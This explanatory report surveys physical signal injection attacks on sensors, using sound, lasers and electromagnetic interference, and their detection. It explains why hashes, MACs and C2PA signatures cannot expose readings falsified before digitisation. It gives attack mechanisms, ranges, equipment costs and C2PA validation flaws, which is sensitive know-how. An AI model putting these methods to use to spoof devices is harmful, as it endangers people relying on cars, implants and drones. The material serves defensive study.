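# Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Perturbations Injected into Physical Sensor Signals

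## How a sensor turns a physical quantity into data, and where a false signal can enter

A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as temperature, sound or acceleration, and reports it as numbers. Cars, drones, pacemakers and phones act on these numbers, often before anyone looks at them. An attacker can change the numbers without touching the device or its software, by sending sound, light, radio waves or electric current into the sensor or its wiring. The injected signal is what the attacker sends, and the perturbation is the change it causes in the reading.

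The research is fairly young. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) traces perhaps the first electromagnetic case to 2009, when a team designing a security protocol for medical implants found that a radio signal could induce a current in an implant's ultrasound receiver, as if sound had arrived. In 2013 Denis Foo Kune and colleagues studied the effect itself and showed that low-power radio signals could make implanted heart devices withhold pacing or deliver a shock. More than 70 attack papers on electromagnetic signals alone had followed by 2025, according to *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review by Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026).

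### From a voice to a command

Consider a phone waiting for a spoken command, since researchers have put false speech into phones and similar devices by every route relevant here. The voice moves a thin diaphragm inside the microphone. The diaphragm is part of the transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. That signal is weak and noisy, so an amplifier enlarges it and a filter removes frequencies outside the range of interest. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) then samples the voltage many thousands of times a second and turns each sample into a number. A digital interface carries the numbers to a processor, where a speech-recognition model identifies the command for the phone to carry out.

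*SoK*, a 2020 review by Yan, Shin and colleagues, notes that other sensors may have several amplifiers or no filter. It also distinguishes passive sensors, which only receive signals, from active ones, which emit a signal and measure its return. Microphones and cameras are passive. A lidar, which is active, sends out laser pulses, measures what comes back and reports a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional points where the pulses hit something.

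Even without an attacker, the number never matches the quantity exactly. An ADC with N bits can give only 2^N different answers between its lowest and highest voltage, so the rounding error can reach

Q = (V_max − V_min) / 2^(N+1).

For a 10-bit converter that covers 0 to 5 volts, Q is about 2.4 millivolts. Electrical noise from the surroundings adds to this, and a perturbation is meaningful only if it can be distinguished from both.

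No stage in the chain checks where its input came from. An amplifier, for example, enlarges any voltage that reaches it, so it matters a lot where a false signal enters.

Sound and light can both introduce false signals at the transducer. Ultrasound is too high for people to hear, but it still moves a microphone's diaphragm, and nonlinearity in the amplifier (output that is not proportional to input) can turn it into ordinary speech. Sound also shakes the tiny mechanical parts of accelerometers and gyroscopes, which resonate at particular frequencies. A laser whose brightness follows a recorded voice warms a microphone's diaphragm in step with the recording. The warming moves the diaphragm, so the microphone outputs a voice signal even in a silent room.

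Electromagnetic interference (EMI), the unwanted voltage that radio waves or connected power lines induce in a circuit, can bypass the transducer. Radiated EMI travels through the air and enters through wires and circuit-board traces, which act as accidental antennas and pick up the signal most efficiently when their length is near a quarter of its wavelength. Attackers often target the stretch between transducer and amplifier because the amplifier then amplifies the false signal along with the true one. Conducted EMI arrives through a power cable or the ground line and leaks into the measuring circuit. It needed far less power in experiments by José Lopes Esteves and Chaouki Kasmi that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe. Voice commands sent by radio reached a phone from 2 metres with 40 watts and from 4 metres with 200, while half a watt was enough at 10 metres through the mains supply of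 a charging phone.

A false signal can also enter through the digital interface, though this route is less obvious. A digital input also reads 0 or 1 by comparing a voltage with a threshold, so strong enough interference on the line can flip bits. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat a digital input as a special kind of ADC.

Whether a false reading causes a wrong action depends on the software that acts on it. In *SoK*, a review for the NDSS 2026 security symposium, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a stabiliser that uses motion sensors to hold a platform steady. Given false motion readings, it corrects for movement that never happened and so shakes the platform. A drone's flight controller, however, can tolerate most of the rapid oscillation that sound induces in a gyroscope, because it resembles disturbances that the controller already handles.

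### Two transfer functions

Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019), in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, reduce the electrical part of this to two transfer functions, that is, two rules that give an output for each input. Suppose an attacker wants a waveform w(t) to appear in the readings. Short wires pick up only fast signals well, so the attacker usually loads w(t) onto a much faster carrier wave and transmits the result, v(t). The circuit's transfer function, H_C, describes how much of v(t) gets in and in what shape. Inside, it adds to the genuine sensor signal s(t) and the noise n(t), and the ADC's transfer function, H_A, describes how the sum becomes data:

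reading = H_A[ s(t) + n(t) + H_C[v(t)] ].

An injection succeeds only if H_C passes the carrier and H_A removes it, leaving a signal close to w(t).

Separating H_C from H_A is useful in practice because H_C depends on the layout of each board, while H_A belongs to the converter chip and its manufacturer could measure it once. Even two circuits with the same components and connections can have different H_C, so engineers have to measure it by sweeping through frequencies. H_C also includes the effects of distance and shielding. If the distance doubles, a radio attacker needs four times the power, equivalent to 6 decibels of extra attenuation.

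The model also defines degrees of success. In an existential injection, the attacker pushes readings off their true value by more than rounding and noise would explain, but doesn't control where they go. A selective injection produces one chosen waveform, and a universal injection can produce any waveform the ADC can represent. Giechaskiel and colleagues tested these goals on a Motorola phone and scored each between 0 and 1, with higher scores for easier injections. Disturbing the microphone reading scored 0.892, while producing a clean tone scored 0.562. Control was imperfect but still good enough to inject speech. The wake phrase "OK Google" worked in ten attempts out of ten on all 26 carrier frequencies, and a complete command worked on 23 of them. However, they fed the signal in by wire through the headphone jack, so the result describes the phone's circuits and is little guide to what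 an attacker across the room could do.

Yan and colleagues extend the idea to the whole chain, giving each component its own transfer function and a possible injected signal. Their version shows that an attack is a sequence of steps, and that a defender can stop it by reliably blocking any one of them.

### What counts as an injection

An in-band signal is of the kind and range that the sensor is designed to measure, such as a laser pulse that imitates a lidar echo. An out-of-band signal is outside that kind or range but still changes the reading, such as ultrasound or a radio wave reaching a microphone. A filter or shield can in principle remove out-of-band signals, but it cannot remove in-band signals without also removing the genuine one.

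Reviews define "out-of-band" signals differently. Yan and colleagues classify signals by frequency alone, while Giechaskiel and Rasmussen consider whether the signal enters through a channel that the sensor uses for measuring. Xiao and colleagues count a signal as out-of-band if it is the wrong form of energy ("cross-field") or the right form at an excessive strength or frequency ("out-of-range"). The 2013 radio attack on heart devices used the same low frequencies as a heartbeat, so Yan and colleagues list it as in-band. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen classify it as out-of-band because the leads should respond only to tissue they touch. A laser that dazzles a camera is in-band for Yan and colleagues but out-of-range for Xiao and colleagues. Statistics on "out-of-band attacks" may therefore not be comparable between these reviews.

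Two related kinds of attack do not inject a false signal into the sensor. The first alters data after the sensor has produced it, for example by editing a stored image or forging messages on a car's internal network. The second changes the physical scene, for example by putting stickers on a road sign so that an image classifier misreads it. The camera records the light from the stickers correctly, and the classifier makes the mistake. Warming a thermometer with a hairdryer is also an attack of the second kind, because the air around the thermometer really is hot.

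### What attackers want, and what they need

Attackers who target sensor readings mainly aim to blind the sensor or spoof it. Blinding makes the sensor useless, for example by driving it to its maximum output with intense light. Spoofing makes it give a plausible but false reading, which is harder. For electromagnetic attacks, Jiang and colleagues explain that an attacker can disrupt a system by transmitting a continuous wave with only a rough idea of the right frequency, but to control the system, the attacker often needs to know when the ADC takes its samples and how large a voltage will arrive.

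Most studies assume an attacker who cannot open or touch the target but has bought an identical device and studied it beforehand. The attacker judges success from outside, by an indicator light or the machine's behaviour, though some studies also assume malware that can read the sensor. To make their test stronger, Giechaskiel and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both transfer functions and the noise statistics, and is constrained only by a voltage limit. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and shapes the injected signal to avoid it.

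Xiao and colleagues graded the practicality of published attacks by the knowledge of the sensor they require, their longest demonstrated range, and the price and size of the equipment. Ultrasound attacks on microphones rate well on all four measures. They need no knowledge of the particular model, have reached about 20 metres, and mostly use equipment that costs under $1,000 and that one person can carry. Sound attacks on motion sensors are harder because the attacker must know the resonant frequency and usually needs a bulky amplifier. Their longest demonstrated range is 7.7 metres. Lasers reach furthest through the air. A hand-held device costing less than $100 can blind an optical sensor from over 10 metres, and equipment costing $1,000 to $5,000 has spoofed a microphone from 25 metres, although holding a beam on a small target at that distance tends to require a tripod. Radiated EMI is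 the least practical, with ranges often of 10 centimetres or less and laboratory equipment that can cost over $10,000.

These grades somewhat overstate what an attacker can do, because they record the best result in each column, and the longest range and the smallest device seldom come from the same experiment. Distance is also hard to compare between studies. Xiao and colleagues rate conducted EMI as long-range because the signal travels more than 10 metres along a cable, while Jiang and colleagues rate it as the shortest-range method because the attacker has to reach the wiring. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the attacker can reach a socket on the same circuit.

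A grade does not capture every limit on an attack. Electromagnetic coupling changes with distance, angle and position, so precise control often works only on a target that stays still in a known place. In nearly all the controlling attacks that Jiang and colleagues reviewed, the attacker could also watch the sensor's output while adjusting the signal, which a real attacker could rarely do. Stronger transmitters might extend the range, but Jiang and colleagues regard most such claims as unverified. The effect is also hard to sustain once the attacker stops transmitting. *SenTrojan* (2026), a paper on malicious circuits hidden inside sensors, gives this as a reason for attackers to plant a vulnerability instead of looking for one.

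### Use outside the laboratory

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2020 that researchers had openly conducted out-of-band attacks only in laboratories. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues mentioned rapid growth in "reported and suspected" electromagnetic attacks, but the cases they catalogued came from research papers, and most were demonstrations at close range. The public record therefore contains no well-documented criminal or military use of out-of-band injection against a sensor. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful spoof would look like an ordinary malfunction and few devices keep the data an investigator would need.

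Attackers routinely jam and spoof satellite navigation. On 28 February 2026, within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships and made some appear to be at airports or a nuclear power plant, according to a shipping intelligence firm's analysis reported by CNN (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, cites an estimate from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 per cent between January and August 2024. In November 2026, around fifty aircraft over the Netherlands lost reliable GPS for about twenty minutes, and Dutch air traffic control thought jamming was the likely cause (IO+, 2026, *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands*).

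These incidents show that states will falsify readings when doing so is easy and useful. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on microphones or accelerometers. A navigation receiver's antenna is designed to pick up faint radio signals, so an attacker can transmit in-band and needs no flaw in the hardware. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen leave GPS out of their survey for this reason.

### How to read a detector's error rates

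Many defences try to detect injection, and studies report their performance in a few standard measures. A detector typically gives each reading a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of clean readings that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it fails to flag. Moving the threshold trades one for the other, as in this made-up example with 1,000 clean readings and 1,000 attacked ones:

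| Alarm threshold | Clean readings flagged | False alarm rate | Attacks missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 20% | 10 | 1% |
| Middle | 50 | 5% | 50 | 5% |
| High | 5 | 0.5% | 240 | 24% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the share of attacks missed, here 5%. The area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds. The curve plots the share of attacks detected against the false alarm rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean reading. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Connecting the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.98.

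Such a figure can overstate how well a detector works. At the high threshold, a detector that checks a sensor 100 times a second with a false alarm rate of 0.5% raises 1,800 false alarms an hour and still misses almost a quarter of the attacks. That miss rate holds only for the attacks in the test, and an adaptive attacker will look for others.

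## Why an injected signal can look like an ordinary reading

A reading under attack is the sum of three quantities,

y = s + n + a,

where s is the true value, n is noise and a is the perturbation. The defender receives only y. Suppose a room thermometer reports 22°C. The room may really be at 22°C, or it may be at 19°C while an injected signal adds 3. The number is the same either way, so the defender cannot tell the two cases apart by inspecting it. Only a value that s could not plausibly take would give the attack away, and an attacker who knows the plausible range can stay inside it.

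Engineers can measure n by recording the sensor when nobody is attacking it. They have no such record of a, which can be anything the hardware allows. In some cases a may even depend on s, for example when a strong injected signal pushes a reading that is already near the sensor's limit.

Yan and colleagues model the injected signal as entering along with ordinary noise, which is hard to separate from the genuine signal once the two mix. In *Sensor Security*, Barua and colleagues (2022) describe real and fake stimuli as combining in the transducer, which converts them together. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that nothing can authenticate the physical measurement itself.

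To separate s from a, the defender needs information that y does not contain. A physical model or a second sensor gives an independent estimate of s. A component that should not respond to s, such as a camera's covered black pixels, can reveal a on its own.

The attacker usually doesn't know the genuine signal s either. To replace s instead of adding to it, the attacker would have to predict it and subtract it, as Giechaskiel and colleagues note. It is therefore easier to add a voice to a microphone's signal in a quiet room than to remove the sound of real footsteps from it.

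Several ordinary properties of sensor hardware can turn an ultrasonic tone or a radio wave into a reading that looks like speech or a change in temperature, even though the original signal resembles neither.

### Aliasing and resonance

An ADC misses whatever the voltage does between samples. If it samples 1,000 times a second, a 5,003 Hz tone completes 5.003 cycles between one sample and the next. The five whole cycles don't change the sampled voltage, so each sample falls 0.003 of a cycle further along the wave than the last. These steps add up to one full cycle every third of a second, so the data show a smooth 3 Hz wave. Fast wheels seem to turn slowly on film for the same reason.

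In symbols, sample number i falls at time i/1,000, and

sin(2π × 5,003 × i/1,000) = sin(2π × 5i + 2π × 3i/1,000) = sin(2π × 3i/1,000),

because whole turns do not change a sine. Engineers call this aliasing, and it affects every frequency above half the sampling rate. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, state the general rule, which with k for the whole number of cycles is

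F = k × F_S + ε, with ε between −F_S/2 and F_S/2.

Here F is the frequency of the injected tone, F_S is the sampling rate and ε is the frequency that appears in the data. In the example, k is 5 and ε is 3 Hz. For a phone's accelerometer, 3 Hz is roughly the rhythm of a runner's steps, so the false reading could easily be mistaken for running.

Such a tone enters a motion sensor through mechanical resonance. An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs, and a gyroscope has a similar structure that the chip keeps vibrating. Electrodes track how far the mass moves, and the circuit converts the distance into a reading of acceleration or rotation. Sound near the structure's natural frequency pushes the mass in time with its own swing, so even weak pushes build up into a large movement. A gyroscope lying still on a table then reports rotation. *Banshee* (2026), a paper on sound attacks against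 stabilised drone cameras, models the false rotation as a sine wave, A sin(2πft + φ), where f is the frequency of the sound.

These sensors resonate at frequencies far above their sampling rates, so a signal injected at resonance will almost inevitably alias. According to Tu and colleagues, accelerometers typically resonate at several thousand hertz and gyroscopes above 19,000 hertz, while the sampling rate is often in the tens or hundreds of hertz.

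It also makes the false signal hard to control. If the ADC in the example speeds up from 1,000 to 1,000.1 samples a second, the false wave slows from 3 Hz to 2.5 Hz, because the tone completes five whole cycles between samples and the drift is multiplied by five. For a gyroscope taking 200 samples a second of a 20,000 Hz tone, the multiplier is 100, so a drift of 0.01 Hz moves the false frequency by 1 Hz. An attacker who wants a gyroscope to report a constant turn needs an alias of exactly 0 Hz, and drift soon makes the reading oscillate, which a controller may treat as noise.

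Tu and colleagues found two ways around this. Many cycles of the tone pass between samples, so an attacker can vary the loudness to make one half of the false wave larger than the other. A small change in frequency can also reverse the false wave's direction. Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices they tested and gave the researchers what they call implicit control over 17. This means they could steer what a device did, for instance by driving the motor of a self-balancing scooter, but could not choose every reading.

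### Nonlinearity, rectification and saturation

Attacks that use radio or ultrasound often depend on nonlinearity. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input v by a constant. A real one also adds a little of the input squared, along with smaller terms of higher order:

output = k₁v + k₂v².

Suppose the attacker loads a waveform w(t), perhaps a recorded voice, onto a fast carrier wave by making the carrier's strength follow it:

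v(t) = A[1 + w(t)] cos(2πft).

The first term of the output is only a larger copy of this fast wave. The squared term is more useful to the attacker. Since cos²x = ½(1 + cos 2x),

v² = (A²/2)[1 + 2w + w²] + (A²/2)[1 + w]² cos(4πft).

The last part oscillates at twice the carrier frequency. A low-pass filter, which blocks fast signals and passes slow ones, removes it together with the first term of the output. This leaves

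k₂A²/2 + k₂A² w(t) + (k₂A²/2) w(t)².

The middle term is the voice, now at ordinary speech frequencies. The sensor's own filter has removed the carrier that brought it in. The other two terms, a steady offset and a distorted copy of the voice, are by-products. If w(t) is a pure tone at full strength, the distorted copy includes an overtone at twice the tone's frequency and a quarter of its amplitude.

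The strength of the false voice is proportional to A², so halving the amplitude of the wave that reaches the amplifier cuts the false voice to a quarter. This helps the defender, because modest shielding reduces the perturbation more than it reduces the wave. Giechaskiel and colleagues took measurements on a phone that mostly followed this square law.

Diodes can have the same effect. Many circuits use them to protect inputs from static electricity, and a diode next to a capacitor can track the changing strength of a carrier, much as a simple radio receiver does. Yan and colleagues report that Denis Foo Kune's team found several such pairs ahead of a microphone's amplifier.

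A diode can also turn a rapid oscillation into a steady offset, which is called rectification. Suppose a sensor puts out a constant 0.5 volts, and interference makes the voltage swing by 1 volt in each direction. Without a diode, the voltage would vary between −0.5 and 1.5 volts and still average 0.5. An ideal protective diode holds the voltage at zero whenever it would go negative. This cuts off the bottom of each trough but leaves the peaks, so the average rises to about 0.61 volts. If the circuit then smooths the signal, the recorded value is a steady 0.61 volts, as it would be if the measured quantity had gone up. Thermometers and pressure sensors are good targets for this because their genuine readings are also nearly constant.

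A component saturates when a signal exceeds what it can handle, and it clips the signal. If an amplifier clips the top and bottom of a wave equally, the average does not change, but if it clips one side more, the average shifts, as with the diode. Timothy Trippel and colleagues used saturation to bias accelerometers in this way, according to Yan and colleagues. Stronger saturation holds the output at its maximum, and Barua and colleagues note that the true input then cannot be recovered. This blinds the sensor, as when an attacker floods a lidar with light, but it is much easier to notice than a small offset.

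Nonlinearity and aliasing can also combine. In one test, Giechaskiel and colleagues put a 10 Hz waveform on a high-frequency carrier and fed it to a converter that takes 19.79 samples a second. Nonlinearity produced an overtone at 20 Hz, which aliasing shifted to 0.21 Hz, the difference between 20 and 19.79. This was the strongest signal in the data. Someone looking only at the data would have seen a slow drift, with little to suggest a high-frequency source.

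### Why a digital filter comes too late

Before the ADC, a filter can remove the 5,003 Hz tone because it is still at 5,003 Hz. After the ADC, the tone is a list of numbers identical to the list that a real 3 Hz vibration would produce, so no program can tell the two apart from those numbers alone. A digital filter could delete everything at 3 Hz, but it would delete real vibrations too. The same problem arises with a voice that nonlinearity has moved into the speech band, although the nonlinearity may also leave visible by-products there.

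Filters ahead of the ADC are in the right place to prevent aliasing, but they are often too weak. They take effect gradually, so frequencies just above the intended limit are weakened but still get through. Yan and colleagues report that Trippel's team found filters of this kind in many accelerometers. The sampling circuit inside every ADC also acts as a low-pass filter, but its cut-off is usually too high to prevent aliasing. In four of the six converters that Giechaskiel and colleagues tested, the cut-off was between about 5 and 67 times the maximum sampling rate. Injection still worked with carrier frequencies several times higher than the cut-off.

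A sharp low-pass filter can help the attacker if it comes after a nonlinear amplifier. By then the amplifier has produced a false low-frequency signal from the attacker's carrier, and the filter keeps that signal while removing the high-frequency remains. Yan and colleagues warn that this can hide the evidence a detector would need.

### How far a reading can shift unnoticed

A perturbation can also be too small to distinguish from the noise. Suppose the defender knows s exactly, which is an unrealistic advantage, and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A test on single readings with a false alarm rate of 1% then raises the alarm whenever a reading is more than 2.58σ from s in either direction.

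Now let the attacker add 0.5σ to every reading. The noise has to exceed 2.08σ to take a reading over the upper threshold, which happens 1.9% of the time. A reading falls below the lower threshold 0.1% of the time. The test therefore catches 2.0% of the attacked readings, only twice its rate of alarms on clean ones. Larger shifts are easier to catch, but they too often get past:

| Shift added by the attacker | Attacked readings flagged | Attacked readings missed |
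|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 1σ | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 2σ | 28.2% | 71.8% |
| 3σ | 66.4% | 33.6% |
| 4σ | 92.3% | 7.7% |

A test for increases alone would do slightly better, catching 3.4% of readings with the half-σ shift. In practice the defender has to estimate s, and errors in the estimate usually make small shifts even harder to detect.

A shift this small can still do damage. Many controllers average their readings to reduce noise, but averaging does not remove a constant perturbation. Because the perturbation persists, a defender can also use repeated tests to accumulate evidence that no single reading provides.

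### Small perturbations and neural networks

A change of half a standard deviation may not matter much in one temperature reading, but it can matter far more when a neural network takes in thousands of values at once. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gives the wrong output.

Small changes can be enough because their effects can add up across many inputs. Suppose a simplified network computes a score by multiplying each of N inputs by a weight and adding the results. If random noise moves every input up or down by a small amount δ, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes in proportion to δ√N. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that every change pushes the score the same way, making the total change proportional to δN, which is larger by a factor of √N. With 22,500 inputs and weights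 of similar size, the attacker's changes move the score 150 times as far as typical noise of the same strength. Real networks are more complex, but for small changes they often behave roughly this way.

To use this fully, an attacker has to set each input separately. An attacker who edits the data can do that, but one who sends a signal into a sensor usually controls only one waveform, which the circuit then reshapes. Changing particular samples also takes precise timing, which Jiang, Long and colleagues found in few electromagnetic attacks. A spoken command needs much less precise timing because it works no matter when it starts.

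In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) estimated how much these limits matter for networks that recognise people or their activities from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. One of the three datasets has 22,500 inputs, as in the example above. The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the network and changed the data just before they reached it. The main attack adjusted the inputs step by step to increase the network's error, with a cap on the total energy of the change. It succeeded 34% to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset.

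Gopalakrishnan and Hailes then restricted the attack to changes that a real radio channel might produce. Neighbouring frequencies had to change together, changes over time had to be smooth, and the signals at different antennas had to be related. The attack's success rate fell to 1% or less. For universal perturbations, where one fixed pattern has to work on many inputs, it fell from 48% to 0.8%.

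The second of these drops overstates the effect of physics. With the channel restrictions alone, universal perturbations still succeeded 22% of the time. The rate fell below 1% only when the researchers also averaged the pattern over batches of data, which was a choice of method rather than a physical limit. The first result has a similar weakness, because the restricted attack was also penalized for looking unlike normal data. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes did not transmit any signals, and a better search within the same limits might find attacks that theirs missed. They also cite work by others who spoofed gestures over the air. The experiment is good evidence that physical delivery reduces an attacker's precision, but it does not show that such attacks are impractical.

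### Coarse injections and the marks they leave

Many real injections are much cruder than the equations suggest. All six converters that Giechaskiel and colleagues tested turned fast carriers into slow signals, but most of the outputs also contained overtones or high-frequency remnants. In three of the converters, these remnants swamped the intended signal until the researchers tuned the carrier by hand. They also had to choose the power carefully, because too much caused clipping and too little left only noise. On the phone, a test tone came through with a similarity of over 0.98 (1 is identical) on one carrier, but below 0.55 on another.

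Whether an injected signal looks ordinary also depends on the type of sensor. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2024) sent interference through the ground wiring that devices in a building share, and tested it on 17 sensors. They could produce a steady bias, a repeating signal or a series of pulses. A speed sensor normally puts out pulses, so false pulses can pass for genuine ones. In a camera, however, the interference appeared as stripes across the picture. Jiang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has limited control over the signal's shape once it is inside the sensor.

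The target's position can make results even less predictable. In *Banshee*, the motors of a drone's camera mount responded very differently to injected sound depending on which way the mount was pointing. These attacks are crude partly because they rely on accidental flaws. *SenTrojan* instead uses malicious circuits that respond to a chosen frequency and strength. The circuits worked in 14 sensors based on six physical principles, but someone has to plant them before the sensor goes into use.

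Marks like these help only if somebody checks for them. The phone that Giechaskiel and colleagues tested accepts distorted speech by design, because it has to tolerate far more noise than was present in the test. A person looking at the screen would easily notice the stripes in *PowerRadio*, but the stripes stopped an automatic system from detecting an intruder, so it raised no alert that might have made someone look. Ordinary interference from nearby equipment can leave similar marks, and Jiang, Long and colleagues regard the difficulty of distinguishing it from an attack as the main weakness of existing methods for detecting an electromagnetic attacker.

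## Why signatures, encryption and dataset checks come too late

The room thermometer in the earlier example reports 22°C because an injected signal adds 3°C to the true 19°C. Suppose its owner keeps every reading for years and protects the archive as well as current cryptography allows.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, so a match with an earlier hash shows that the file has not changed since. An attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash can get past this check. This is one reason to add a digital signature. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that a holder of the private key signed exactly these data.

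Two devices that exchange many messages often use a message authentication code (MAC) instead, because it takes less computation. They share a secret key, and each computes a short tag from the key and the message. If the tags agree, the message came from someone with the key and nobody altered it on the way. A counter in each message lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an attacker has recorded and sent again. Encryption hides data from people without the key, but it gives no evidence that the data are true.

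### One false reading, traced through the checks

The thermometer's ADC turns a voltage into the number 22. The thermometer computes a tag over this number and a counter, then sends all three to a gateway. The gateway computes the same tag and accepts the reading. At midnight the gateway signs the day's readings. A server verifies the signature, encrypts the file and stores its hash. A year later an analyst decrypts the file and recomputes the hash, which matches the stored one.

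Every check succeeded, and none of them malfunctioned, because nobody changed the number after the ADC produced it. If k is the key, c the counter and y the reading, the tag is

t = MAC(k, c, y).

Both 19 + 3 and 22 + 0 give y = 22, so they give the same tag. The same is true of any hash or signature of y, and a longer key would not change this.

Putting the transducer, the ADC and a microcontroller on one chip does not help either, even if cryptography protects the chip's digital output. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that sound has changed the readings of gyroscopes and accelerometers built this way. Protection can even make a false reading more harmful because people have more reason to believe it, which Jang (2025) calls "garbage in, gospel out" in *Signing Right Away*.

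### Signing inside the sensor

Cryptography protects sensor data best when it starts as close to the ADC as possible. In a phone, for example, the link between the image sensor and the processor normally has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker with access to the hardware can feed fabricated video into it. The phone treats the video as its own recording, and an app that signs photos will sign images taken from it.

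*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes a signature chip placed directly after the ADC. In Jang's design, the image sensor and the processor first authenticate each other. The sensor then encrypts each frame and adds a MAC and a counter. A hardware-isolated part of the processor checks the frame, converts it to an ordinary image file and signs the result, so other software on the phone never handles an unsigned image. For cars, MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* offers a comparable way to authenticate components and protect image data, and the alliance's *Automotive Imaging Systems* recommends protection from the source inside each image sensor to the control unit that uses the data.

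Jang describes the chain of trust as starting when photons strike the sensor. That is too generous, because the sensor computes its MAC over pixel values that it has already digitised. The chain starts at the number, which decides what such a design can stop:

| What the attacker does | What happens with authentication from the sensor chip onward |
|---|---|
| Edits a stored reading or image | The check fails and exposes the change |
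| Connects a false source in place of the sensor | The handshake fails because the source lacks a valid key |
| Replays an old frame | The check fails because the counter is wrong |
| Flips bits on the line from sensor to processor | The check fails, but the true reading is lost too |
| Alters data in software after the last check | The false data pass |
| Obtains the signing key | The false data pass |
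| Injects sound, light or radio waves ahead of the ADC | The false data pass |
| Points the camera at a screen | The false data pass |

Authentication catches only one kind of signal injection, bit flipping. It makes spoofing the sensor this way impractical, but an attacker can still flip bits to blind the sensor. A malicious circuit planted in the sensor's analog stage would also produce readings that pass authentication.

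Altering data in software is a practical concern because most systems process readings before using them. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) studies a system that confirms a device's location from a picture and measured distances. Without visiting the place, the attacker estimates the distances from public photographs. The attacker inserts them after the sensor takes its measurements, so a tamper-resistant sensor alone does not prevent the attack.

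### Content credentials

Signing at capture is most developed for photographs. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a media file. The history contains assertions, such as which camera took the picture and what edits followed, and a hash ties it to the image. According to C2PA (2025), these credentials show that the history is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a list of trusted parties, but not that the history is true.

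C2PA's threat model lists an attacker who inserts data between a camera's lens and its processor, another who photographs a television, and optical illusions, where the camera "correctly records and signs what came through the camera lens". An injected signal that changes a camera's pixels before digitisation falls in the same category as the optical illusions, because the signing works as designed.

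The C2PA standard also has flaws in the checks it was designed to provide. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that versions 2.2 to 2.4 do not require validation software to check whether a certificate has been revoked. After Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. A trusted timestamp lets a C2PA signature remain valid after its certificate is no longer valid, but Golaszewski and colleagues could replace timestamps without detection. They were also able to change the GPS position, itself a sensor reading, in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone left that field outside the signed part of the file.

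Better specifications and software can repair these faults, but photographing a screen is harder to prevent. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) showed 43 people eight original photos and eight photos of a television displaying a picture. The participants knew what to look for and were right 50.15% of the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues then used a phone's depth sensor to measure the real distances in a scene, and compared them with the distances the picture appeared to show. A flat surface that seems to contain a deep room is suspicious. The method was about 95% accurate on an iPhone and 74% accurate on a Samsung phone, where its false positive rate was almost 18%.

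The comparison cannot expose a doctored contract on a screen, because a real contract is also flat. It also relies on the depth sensor, an active sensor that an attacker might spoof, and Liu and colleagues assume that nobody attacks the camera's hardware. *Chimera* (Park, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) shows that checks on the picture itself can fail too. Its signed fakes fooled software for detecting both photographed screens and AI-generated images.

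Authenticating the measured quantity itself would require signing it at its source. Operators can do this with satellite navigation signals, but room temperature has no signature to check.

### What official guidance covers

The main official guidance on this subject is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers data at rest thoroughly. The agencies recommend AES-256 encryption, certified storage devices, hashes to reveal changes in storage or transit, signatures on the original data and every revision, and a signed, append-only record of changes. They also tell developers to abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

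For data collection, the agencies prioritise integrity, authenticity, encryption, access controls and secure transfer. They ask organisations to verify "as much as possible" that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and to sign it at that point. Sensor data signed this way is signed even later than data signed on the chip. The guidance does not discuss physical signals that make a sensor give false readings.

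Its main examples come from the web, where hashes work well. Some public image datasets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy expired domains and replace the pictures behind them. The agencies estimate that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the curator published a hash of each original picture, anyone who downloads a replacement can detect it by checking the hash. This works because the original picture existed before the attack. A thermometer under attack never produces the correct reading of 19, so there is no original to hash.

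The NSA and its partners acknowledge the same difficulty for data scraped from the open web, where nobody has approved an original. For such data, they suggest trusting an item only if many independent sites agree on it. The equivalent for sensors is to compare readings from several sensors.

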